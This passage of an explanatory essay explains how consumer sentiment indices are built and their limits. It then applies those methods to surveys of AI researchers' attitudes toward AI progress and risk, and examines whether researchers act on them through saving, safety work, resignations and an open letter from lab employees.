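- their family is better or worse off financially than a year ago;
- they expect it to be better or worse off a year from now;
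- they expect good or bad times for the country's businesses over the next twelve months;
- they expect mostly good times, or widespread unemployment or depression, over the next five years;
- now is a good or bad time to buy major household items, such as a refrigerator.

Three of these questions measure expectations, the one about household items measures an attitude, and the one about the past year measures how people think their finances have changed. None covers what people have bought or intend to buy.

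The *balance score* for each question is the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, plus 100 so that it can't be negative. If 40% of people expect to be better off, 25% expect to be worse off and the rest expect no change, the score is 115. The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the rest of the procedure, which is to round each score to a whole number and combine the five:

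$$\text{ICS}=\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5}{6.7558}+2.0$$

The five scores added up to 675.58 in 1966, the base period, so dividing by 6.7558 turns that year's total into 100. The 2.0 corrects for changes in how the university drew its sample in the 1950s. From 1972 until November 1981, the correction was 2.7. If the five scores were 80, 115, 70, 75 and 100, they would add up to 440 and the index would be 67.1.

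The index's neutral point, where favourable and unfavourable answers are equally common on every question, is 76. It is below 100 because favourable answers were ahead by an average of 35 percentage points in 1966. The index stood at 55.2 in July 2026 (University of Michigan, 2026). Under the formula, that corresponds to an average balance score of about 72, which means unfavourable answers were ahead by about 28 points.

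The five questions have equal weight in the sum, but a question whose score swings by 30 points will move the index far more than one whose score hardly changes. A designer could give more weight to the questions that best predicted spending in the past, but those weights might fit coincidences in the old data.

### Scoring researchers' views on the pace of AI

One question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey is well suited to a sentiment index. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed affects all projects equally.

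| Preferred rate of progress | Share | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% | Favourable |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | Favourable |
| No change | 26.9% | Neutral |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | Unfavourable |
| Much slower | 4.8% | Unfavourable |

In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower progress, so the balance score is 100 + 38.4 − 34.7, or 103.7. The 3.7-point lead for faster progress could be chance, depending on how many respondents answered this question. The margin of error on the score would be about 3.2 points either way if all 2,778 answered, and about 4.5 if half did.

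Very different groups can have the same score.

| Group | Faster | Current speed | Slower | Balance score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 38.4% | 26.9% | 34.7% | 103.7 | 85 |
| Indifferent group (invented) | 3.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 103.7 | 19 |
| Polarised group (invented) | 51.85% | 0% | 48.15% | 103.7 | 100 |

The indifferent and polarised groups have the same balance score but different standard deviations when each answer is scored as +100, 0 or −100. Nearly everyone in the indifferent group is content with the current speed, while a proposal to change it would split the polarised group evenly. The actual respondents are much closer to the polarised group. Anyone who publishes a balance score should therefore include the share of neutral answers.

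The balance score also leaves out how strongly people feel. Giving "much" answers twice the weight of "somewhat" answers raises the score to about 107, because most people who want a large change want faster progress. The median respondent, however, chose the current speed. A newspaper could accurately report a slight preference for faster progress, a somewhat clearer one, or no preference, depending on which summary it used.

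Changes in this score over time would be hard to interpret because the "current speed" changes too. If progress has accelerated since 2023, a researcher who was content with the speed then and wants the same speed today will answer "slower", which lowers the balance score even though her opinion hasn't changed. Asking separately how fast people think AI is progressing would help to distinguish a change of opinion from a change of speed.

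The assumption that all projects change speed together also limits what the answers can predict. An engineer might want the whole field to slow down but oppose a slowdown at her own company because she expects its rivals to overtake it. Her answer would then poorly predict her reaction to a pause there.

### Choosing questions that belong together

Adding up answers makes most sense when they reflect one underlying outlook, as they roughly do for American households. Kamdar and Ray (2023) report in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption* that a single "sentiment" factor describes households' economic beliefs well, whatever their politics. People who are gloomy about one part of the economy tend to be gloomy about the others, so a single number loses relatively little information.

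AI researchers' views are hard to place on a single scale. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes from HLMI. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, and of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. An index that counted good outcomes as favourable and bad ones as unfavourable could give the same score to a researcher who expects either utopia or extinction and one who expects AI to change very little.

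An index of researchers' views would therefore need at least two parts, one for how much they expect AI to change and another for how they feel about it. An early date for HLMI belongs only in the first part, because one respondent who expects HLMI soon may be delighted and another terrified.

Questions with numerical answers also need a scoring rule, which can affect how much opinion seems to have changed. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. An index based on the median would have doubled, while one based on the mean would have risen by about an eighth. Because so many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them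 change their minds.

Once the questions and scoring rules are settled, the designer chooses a base period. An index of enthusiasm for rapid AI development might combine three balance scores from 2023, with 104 for the question about the pace of progress and invented scores of 150 and 40 for two other questions. The scores add up to 294, so dividing the total by 2.94 sets the index to 100 in 2023. If the scores in the next survey were 90, 150 and 39, the index would fall to about 95. Nearly all of the fall would come from the question about pace, but readers could see that only if the organisers published the three scores separately.

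### Attitudes minus behaviour

If a sentiment index gave points for behaviour, such as working on safety, as well as for concern about AI, a worried researcher who has done nothing could get the same score as an unconcerned one who took a safety job because it paid well. Researchers also couldn't use the index to test whether concern predicts behaviour, since behaviour would already be part of it.

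Subtracting a behaviour index from an attitude index gives a gap score. Both indices must use the same unit, which is hard to find for measures such as concern about AI and hours of safety work. Statisticians often solve this problem by rescaling both measures to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The average gap is then always zero, so the scores can show who does less than others with similar attitudes, but not whether people in general do too little.

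Gap scores for individuals are also noisy. If *x* and *y* are measures with equal variance and independent errors, *r*<sub>xx</sub> and *r*<sub>yy</sub> are their reliabilities (the fraction of variation that isn't noise) and *r*<sub>xy</sub> is the correlation between them, the reliability of the difference is:

$$r_{\text{gap}}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{xx}+r_{yy})-r_{xy}}{1-r_{xy}}$$

If both measures have a variance of 1, the difference between them has a total variance of 2 − 2*r*<sub>xy</sub>. Real differences between people account for *r*<sub>xx</sub> + *r*<sub>yy</sub> − 2*r*<sub>xy</sub> of this, because subtraction removes what the measures share but leaves the errors of both. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the formula.

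If both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.6, the gap score has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Half of the variation in the gap is noise, compared with only a fifth of the variation in each measure. If the correlation were zero, the reliability would still be 0.8. Gap scores are therefore least reliable when attitudes and behaviour are closely related.

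This matters most when someone uses the scores to pick out individuals or to find which kinds of people have large gaps. The average gap in a large group is more reliable because random errors mostly cancel out.

A gap score also correlates with the measures used to calculate it. In the same example, people who value something more tend to have larger gaps, with a correlation of about 0.45, simply because their attitude is part of the calculation. A researcher could easily present this as a discovery that the most committed people fall furthest short of their ideals.

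### Research that people value but rarely do

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, used a gap score to study researchers in AI safety and ethics. They wanted to know why researchers in a field concerned with harm to people so seldom collect data from people through interviews, surveys or experiments. Of the 93 participants, recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, 32 did technical work, 26 studied the social side of AI, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory.

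Participants rated how often they did human research, both overall and for eight particular kinds, from "never" to "always". They also rated how far they would incorporate each kind in their work, from "definitely not" to "definitely". Bo and colleagues converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 4 and subtracted practice from aspiration. The gap was positive in all four disciplines and for every kind of research. They conclude that researchers value human research more than they currently practise it.

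There is good evidence that obstacles explain some of the gap. When asked what had limited their human research, participants rated lack of time 2.6 out of 4 on average and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.2 for doubts about whether such studies are robust or useful. In an interview, one researcher described losing a grant for a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A doctoral student with no budget may sincerely want to run experiments with people but still spend her whole degree on benchmarks.

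Lack of time is partly a matter of priorities. One participant described a colleague who had time for research but preferred not to spend it on the large human-subjects study he was running. He wanted to go back to a benchmark, which could produce a good result in a few months.

The aspiration question may also have made it too easy to approve of every method. Its wording suggested that participants think about how relevant or useful each method would be if they used it, so they could call all eight kinds of research useful without choosing between them. A better test would ask researchers to divide 100 hours between the methods, first as they would like to and then as they actually do. To give one method more hours than it gets now, they would have to give another fewer, so some of the gaps would be negative.

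The two scales don't measure quite the same thing either. A researcher who would "definitely" include a field study in one project out of five might score 4 for aspiration and 1 for practice, a gap of 3, even if she runs as many field studies as she wants. Another who never runs them scores 0 for practice, so her gap can't be negative whatever her aspiration score. If many participants are near the bottom of the practice scale, the average gap is almost certain to be positive.

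Bo and colleagues say they probably reached too few people who are resistant to human research, and suggest that the true effects are therefore stronger than those they found. That may be right for differences between disciplines, but the average gap between valuing human research and doing it would probably shrink if more sceptics took part, because someone who neither values human research nor does any has a gap of zero.

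The gap score also hides how much each group values the research. Participants who study the social side of AI scored higher than technical researchers on both practice and aspiration, and the difference was clearer for practice scores. Technical researchers may therefore have the larger gap even though they value this kind of research less. A reader who saw only the gap scores might conclude that technical researchers are the most frustrated by a lack of opportunity.

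### Does consumer sentiment predict spending?

The University of Michigan calls its surveys a key indicator of the economy's future course. It points out that the US Commerce Department and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have both used its measures of expectations in their composite leading indicators. To be useful in this way, sentiment has to move before spending does, but it doesn't have to cause the change in spending or contain information that other statistics lack.

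When a factory closes, its workers become gloomier and also spend less. Sentiment then predicts spending, but so do the unemployment figures. Economists deal with this by estimating an equation such as:

$$\Delta C_{t+1}=a+bS_t+cZ_t+e_{t+1}$$

Here Δ*C* is the growth of household spending in the next period, *S* is current sentiment, *Z* is other data that forecasters already have, such as incomes and share prices, and *e* is the part of spending growth that the equation doesn't predict. The equation is estimated with and without *S*. If including *S* hardly improves the forecasts, sentiment adds little to the other data, even if it closely follows spending on its own.

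Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox set the pattern for this research with *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?* (1994). They found that past values of the Michigan index explained about 14% of the variation in the next quarter's spending growth, and that the index kept some of its predictive power when they included other data. Ludvigson reviewed the evidence in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (2004) and concluded that much of the information in consumer confidence is also in other economic and financial indicators, so confidence adds only a modest amount of its own.

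The university also publishes an Index of Consumer Expectations, which uses only the three questions about the future and leaves out the other two. Kwan and Cotsomitis (2004), in *Can Consumer Attitudes Forecast Household Spending in the United States?*, found that this shorter index improves forecasts more than the full index does for every category of spending they examined.

Sentiment may also contain news that hasn't reached the official statistics. Households know, for example, whether their own employer is losing orders. Barsky and Sims (2009), in *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, found that unexpected changes in confidence carry additional information about economic activity far into the future. AI company staff could be a similar source of early information because they see models before anyone else does. An index of their expectations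 might then help forecast AI progress even if none of them acted on those expectations.

Survey answers can contain this kind of information even when they are persistently wrong. *Consumer Sentiment* (2001), an analysis of the individual answers behind the Michigan index, found that households' forecast errors didn't average out even over almost twenty years. A constant bias does little harm to an index, because if people are always too gloomy by the same amount, changes in their answers still show when things are getting worse.

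The relationship between consumer sentiment and spending has recently weakened. Before 2020, the correlation between the Michigan index and annual growth in consumer spending averaged 0.69 over ten-year periods, but it is now close to zero, according to the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026). The correlation for the rival index from the Conference Board, a business research group, has fallen from 0.60 to about 0.35. The Chicago Fed also tested forecasts made since April 2022. Those that used either the Michigan index or a corrected version of it were mostly less accurate than forecasts made without sentiment data, although the corrected version has done better since late 2025.

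Part of the problem is that the university began to replace telephone interviews with a web questionnaire in April 2024, and the average respondent became noticeably less optimistic. The Chicago Fed estimates that the index was about 10 points too low soon afterwards and is now 25 to 30 points too low. The web format can't be the only cause, because Morning Consult asks the same five questions online and its index has not fallen in the same way.

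Changes of government are a clearer test because they suddenly change many people's expectations without immediately changing their incomes. Americans become more optimistic about the economy when their party wins the White House and more pessimistic when it loses. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found large shifts of this kind after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no effect on household spending in administrative records.

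People may have used the survey to show support for their party, or they may have sincerely changed their minds about the national economy but kept spending according to their own pay and savings. Kamdar and Ray dispute the finding itself, arguing that political affiliation plays a central role in what households consume as well as in what they expect. Mian and colleagues have the advantage of spending records that don't depend on survey answers, but the question isn't settled.

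Something similar could happen with AI researchers. If their views on the pace of progress come to signal which camp they belong to, a famous resignation or a president's speech could change thousands of survey answers without changing anyone's research. Questions about respondents' own plans might be less affected than questions about humanity's future.

### What an index of AI researchers would need

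None of the surveys described so far combines its answers into an ongoing sentiment index of AI researchers or company staff, though a company may keep one privately. The closest equivalent is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the numerical forecasts of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The panel's results are separate forecasts, such as the year in which AI will manage a given task, and are not combined into a measure of sentiment.

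An index would need a panel with a stable composition. If 1,000 researchers have a balance score of 110, and 500 newcomers with a score of 80 join them, the combined score falls to 100 although nobody has changed their mind. The AI Impacts sample could drift in this way. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where the survey finds its names. The University of Michigan uses a rotating panel, in which some people answer again and others are new. The repeat interviews show whether individuals have changed their minds, and the new members keep the panel from ageing.

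The question wording also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about the development of the most powerful models, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly 40% wanted to slow it down, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. At most about a fifth can have wanted to speed up, so the balance score is no higher than about 65, compared with 103.7 in 2023. Opinion may well have shifted in those three years, but the size of the shift can't be measured from these two scores, because Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models and offered a halt as an option.

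When a question has to change, the organisers can ask the old and new versions at the same time. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023, when they added work on bias to their examples of AI safety research. They showed one random group the old list and another the new one, then asked how much society should prioritise such research. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly, so they could combine the answers of all 1,329 people. If the answers had differed, they could have used the difference to adjust the earlier figures.

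Timing also matters, because a single announcement can change opinions in this field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May, near its end, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the relevant benchmark. People who answered before and after that addition may have had different evidence. An index should publish its interview dates and preferably keep them close together.

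Measuring behaviour would require separate questions, such as how respondents divided their working hours in the past month, and ideally records to check the answers against. A general attitude predicts any single act poorly, so the organisers should combine several acts into a behaviour index. They should choose the acts before seeing the results, because otherwise they could keep only the ones that happen to match respondents' attitudes.

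The organisers would then have to publish the validation results, including any failures. In place of the incomes and share prices in the spending equation, a test on AI researchers would use facts such as each person's field, seniority, employer and behaviour in the previous year. A researcher who worked on safety last year will probably do so again, so an index of concern is useful only if it improves on that prediction.

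Validating an annual index by comparing its ups and downs with what the whole field does would take too long. Ten years would produce only ten readings, and a correlation of 0.5 across ten pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Following 1,000 individuals from one year to the next would give a much more precise answer after the second survey.

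## What researchers do about the future they say they expect

Nobody seems to have followed AI researchers from year to year to see whether their expectations change what they do. The evidence comes from personal accounts, survey questions about hypothetical situations, and public actions such as petitions and resignations. It is weaker for private decisions than for work and protest.

### Saving and children

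Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around by then. Other people who expect powerful AI soon describe smaller changes. In an online discussion, one person's expected date for powerful AI had moved about twenty years earlier within a few months. That person was still saving for retirement, but spent more freely, gave money only to reduce existential risk and was moving into AI work. Another person felt torn about having children.

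These accounts represent few researchers. Soares leads an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, and people who join a discussion about living with short timelines are probably the ones most upset by the forecasts. Someone who accepted the same forecast and changed nothing has little reason to write about it. There seem to be no representative data on AI researchers' savings, pensions or family plans, so nobody knows how many of them save less or put off having children.

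Even good data would be hard to interpret without knowing how much a belief should change. Suppose a person earns money in the first of two periods and lives on her savings in the second. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. She cares equally about both periods, and her savings earn no return. With probability *p* they become useless, either because she is dead or because AI has made everything so cheap that she doesn't need them. If she saves a share *s* of her income, her expected satisfaction depends on:

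$$U(s)=\ln(1-s)+(1-p)\ln s$$

She does best when moving one more dollar from the present to the future would gain exactly as much as it loses, which means that 1/(1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*)/*s*. Solving for *s* gives:

$$s=\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

| Chance that savings become useless | Share of income saved | Saved for every $1,000 she would otherwise save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $1,000 |
| 5% | 48.7% | $974 |
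| 10% | 47.4% | $947 |
| 50% | 33.3% | $667 |
| 90% | 9.1% | $182 |

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If she treated that as the chance that her savings become useless, she would cut her saving by $26 in every $1,000, a change she might not notice. Someone who thought the chance was 50% would still save two-thirds of the usual amount. Only someone nearly certain of it would have reason to save almost nothing, so a modest change in saving doesn't prove that a researcher's forecast is insincere.

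Adding a return on savings would not change these figures. With logarithmic satisfaction, a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means she needs to save less, and the two effects cancel.

Expecting rapid progress can also be a reason to save more. Suppose the same person would normally earn equal wages in both periods, and so have no need to save, but there is a 10% chance that AI will eliminate her second wage. She should then save 20% of her first wage instead of nothing. This is a much larger change than the drop from 50% to 47% caused by a 10% chance that her savings will become useless. A researcher who sincerely expects AI to take over most of her work could therefore save more than her sceptical colleagues.

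People also adjust less than such models predict, as Vanguard's investors did, so differences in rent, age and family wealth would probably hide the effect of a 5% or 10% risk. The type of account people choose is no better as a test. Savers in the United States can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, a retirement account that shelters growth from tax, at any time, so even someone who expects the world to end in 2030 has little reason to prefer an ordinary taxable account.

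Decisions about children are even harder to interpret. A couple who expect a catastrophe might decide against having a child, or might have one sooner to have more years together. Since the same forecast could lead to either choice, a survey that only counted births would miss the connection.

### Working on safety

Researchers have more freedom to act on their expectations when they choose what to work on. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning authors a similar question in September and October 2019, in the survey that also produced the 2019 forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the questionnaire, and 68% of those wanted safety to have higher priority.

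In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only 15% of respondents chose the highest level of familiarity with safety research, which the form explained as having worked on the topic. Respondents' answers could be sincere and consistent despite the large apparent gap between attitude (68%) and reported behaviour (15%).

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety and 680 think safety should have more priority. If the 680 want the amount of safety research to double, 50 more people have to move into it. At least 580 of the 680 could then keep working on other topics and still get the increase they wanted. The question is about how society should divide its effort, and a researcher can want more safety research without wanting to do it.

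Skills and money also limit who can move into safety research. A specialist in chip design may have little to offer the field, and a doctoral student on a grant for medical imaging can't spend it on something else. Bo and colleagues found that lack of time and funding held back researchers who wanted to do more studies with people, and the same obstacles probably apply here. Researchers can also consider a problem important without seeing it as a priority. AI Impacts' respondents mostly rated Stuart Russell's problem as very important but did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

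The definition of safety affects both sides of the comparison. In 2016 AI Impacts defined safety research as research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Zhang and colleagues defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. An engineer who stops an image classifier from failing on blurred photographs is doing safety research by the second definition but perhaps not by the first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their broader wording may explain part of the rise from 49% to 68%.

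These percentages are hard to compare with the share of AI papers about safety, because that share also depends on what counts as safety research. Counting all work on robustness gives a much larger share than counting only work on controlling very advanced systems, so the choice of definition can shrink or widen the apparent gap between what researchers want and what they publish. Paper counts also miss unpublished research inside companies, where many safety researchers now work.

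Researchers' job changes are hard to classify. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* (2026). In July 2026 he was listed among the Anthropic staff who had signed a letter about the pace of AI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI to work on safety. Both chose jobs that fit a serious concern about AI, but they worked for companies at the frontier, so an outside observer could count either of them as acting on the concern or ignoring it.

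### Refusing military work

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers what they would do if their employer took on work they opposed. Each respondent first gave an opinion on two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random. The share who strongly opposed other researchers doing such work was 58% for lethal autonomous weapons, 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% for military logistics. Respondents who strongly or somewhat opposed a use then picked from a list the actions they would take if their own organisation decided to pursue it.

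Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid taking part, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Even among those who opposed work on logistics, only 7.5% said they would do nothing.

These are intentions about a situation that most respondents had never faced. The closest observed case was in 2018, a year before the survey, when Google was working on Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage by computer. Zhang and colleagues report that over 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) gives the number as roughly 4,000 and adds that several resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. In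 the 2019 survey, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

If "several" means ten, about one in 400 of the petitioners resigned. The gap between this and the 31% is weak evidence that researchers greatly exaggerate their willingness to act. The petitioners came from all over Google, whereas the survey covered people who had published at two research conferences, most of them academics. Analysing drone footage is also closer to surveillance than to an autonomous weapon, and far fewer respondents objected strongly to surveillance. Finally, "resign or threaten to resign" includes private threats, which leave no public record.

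More importantly, the petition worked. Someone who intended to resign if Google went ahead with military AI never had to, because Google backed down first. Survey respondents had to answer about an employer that had already made its decision, without knowing whether it would later reverse it.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, but Google signed a classified contract the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract allows use for any lawful government purpose. It includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers quoted by The Decoder say this isn't binding.

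Resignations followed over the next six months. A Google director left in June over the military contracts, according to Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced his departure in July. He had first gathered more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent the lab's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, and a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) describes interviews with several workers, including some who had recently left DeepMind.

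Even twenty resignations would be only about 3% of the people who signed the April letter, who were presumably among the staff most opposed to the contract. That is far below the 42% of opponents who chose "resign or threaten to resign" in 2019. The comparison is still imperfect because the contract was not openly for autonomous weapons, but this time a successful protest can't explain why so few people resigned. The hypothetical answers probably overstate how many people would leave.

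Stated intentions seem to be a better guide to the order in which people act. In the survey, majorities of those opposed said they would avoid the project, raise concerns with a superior or sign a petition, while fewer said they would resign or threaten to. Turner followed much the same order. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes fighting the deal from inside before he gave up. He was worried but still employed there in May and had left by August, so a survey's findings about him would have depended on when it was taken.

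Others objected and stayed. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of the contract and wondered how he was supposed to do his work. Three months later, the signatory list for the letter about the pace of AI still gave Google as his employer. Criticising an employer by name is risky even for someone who doesn't resign, and counting only departures would miss it.

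### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published that letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories think AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and they warn that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

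The number of signatories rose quickly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) preserved a copy of the list from late on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the letter's site gave a total of 1,324 by 2 August.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi relays Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each lab's workforce that had signed the letter by the first evening.

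| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough because Trask took his staff totals from LinkedIn profiles and counted signatures by searching the web page for company names, which may have counted some people twice if they also left comments. For Google, he divided signatures from the whole company, including its cloud business, by DeepMind's staff alone, so DeepMind's true share must be lower than 1.9%. The shares also kept rising, and by October 394 OpenAI employees had signed, nearly 4% of Trask's staff total for the company.

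About 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's had not signed the letter by the first evening, but this doesn't mean they disagreed with it. Some had probably not seen it, and others may have feared for their jobs or thought the request too weak. thezvi also notes that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, which makes the list poor evidence of how common the concern is.

Signing also involved little risk or sacrifice. The letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown but doesn't call for one now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer. This might help explain why Anthropic's share was so high, although OpenAI's share was much lower despite its endorsement.

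The signatories' comments show that their views differ widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather any such attempt be planned than improvised. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the present pace dangerous. David Clyde, who works on training new models at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Since people with such different views signed, the number of signatures can't be treated as the number of employees who want to slow down.

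Some signatories later left their companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He gave up money by leaving then, which makes his resignation stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature. He still owns OpenAI shares, so he did not give up everything, but a slowdown could also cost him money.

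Liguori also signed the letter, but Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned over military contracts, not speculative fears about an AI apocalypse. An observer who matched the letter's signatories to later resignations without knowing her stated reason would have wrongly counted her as acting on the letter's concerns.

Three more signatories, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the beginning of October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company dismissed them, deny leaking to the press, and say that they followed the rules as they understood them when working with outside organisations. This is only their side of the dispute, and they don't claim that signing the letter contributed to their dismissal. A dismissal is the employer's decision, so it reveals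 little about whether the three would have left by choice. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three said the dismissals might have a "chilling" effect. If so, fewer people could sign the next letter even if nobody has become less worried.

Coxon's and Liguori's are two resignations among 1,324 signatories in about three months. Ordinary turnover must have removed many more. If 10% of staff leave each year, about 33 signatories would have left in that time, most without telling a journalist why. News reports can show that a few people resigned in protest, but not whether signatories leave more often than their colleagues.

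### Seeing a serious risk and continuing to build

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

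Critics have long asked why people who believe AI might cause human extinction keep building it, and many conclude that these people don't really believe it. The critics may be partly right, because announcing a 10% risk of extinction is easy and makes a company's product sound powerful. But people who don't profit from the belief hold it too. Academic authors with nothing to sell make up much of AI Impacts' sample, which gave a median estimate of 5%. Coxon also claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit more fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe.

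Coxon addressed the charge himself in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in the risks, which would make them neither liars nor believers in the usual sense. They may give a number when asked, as many survey respondents seem to do with dates for HLMI, without letting it guide any decision. By his account, people at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog, reproduces the quoted post in English.

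The race is at least a coherent argument for continuing. If rivals will build the same systems anyway, a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to someone less careful. In his comment on the July letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI similarly writes that no single actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it about the others, so each company's decision to continue gives the others a reason to continue. Coxon objects that speeding up requires extraordinary confidence that no better path is available.

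An individual engineer can likewise argue that if she leaves, the company will hire someone else. This is most convincing for common skills and least convincing for the highest-paid staff, since a company has no reason to pay a fortune for someone it can easily replace. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong, which would make little sense if replacements were easy to find. The same argument also applies to the good a safety researcher does, since another researcher might do it in her place.

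She might reply instead that her own contribution is too small to matter. Suppose the 26,259 people in Trask's count together create a 10% chance of extinction and are equally responsible for it, so that each person's share of the risk is about four in a million. Leaving would reduce her own chance of dying by that amount, which is a weak reason to give up a good job. But across eight billion people, the same reduction would prevent about 30,000 expected deaths. If a replacement would do 99% as much harm, she would still prevent about 300 by leaving.

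These employees aren't really equally responsible, and some of them probably reduce the risk. The calculation still shows that her small contribution excuses her only if she cares mainly about herself. Such a person could sincerely believe in the risk and stay, but someone who says she works for humanity's benefit needs another reason to stay.

Researchers may work at AI companies because they hope to influence them. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in his comment on the letter that safety teams have to sprint to prevent new risks every few months. If nobody at the companies did this work, their models would presumably be more dangerous. Wiblin thinks staff have achieved a lot with modest effort by objecting internally or leaving publicly. At Google, the 2018 protest succeeded and the 2026 one failed. Employees also have difficulty disproving their hope of influence,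 because they can always believe that their next objection will work.

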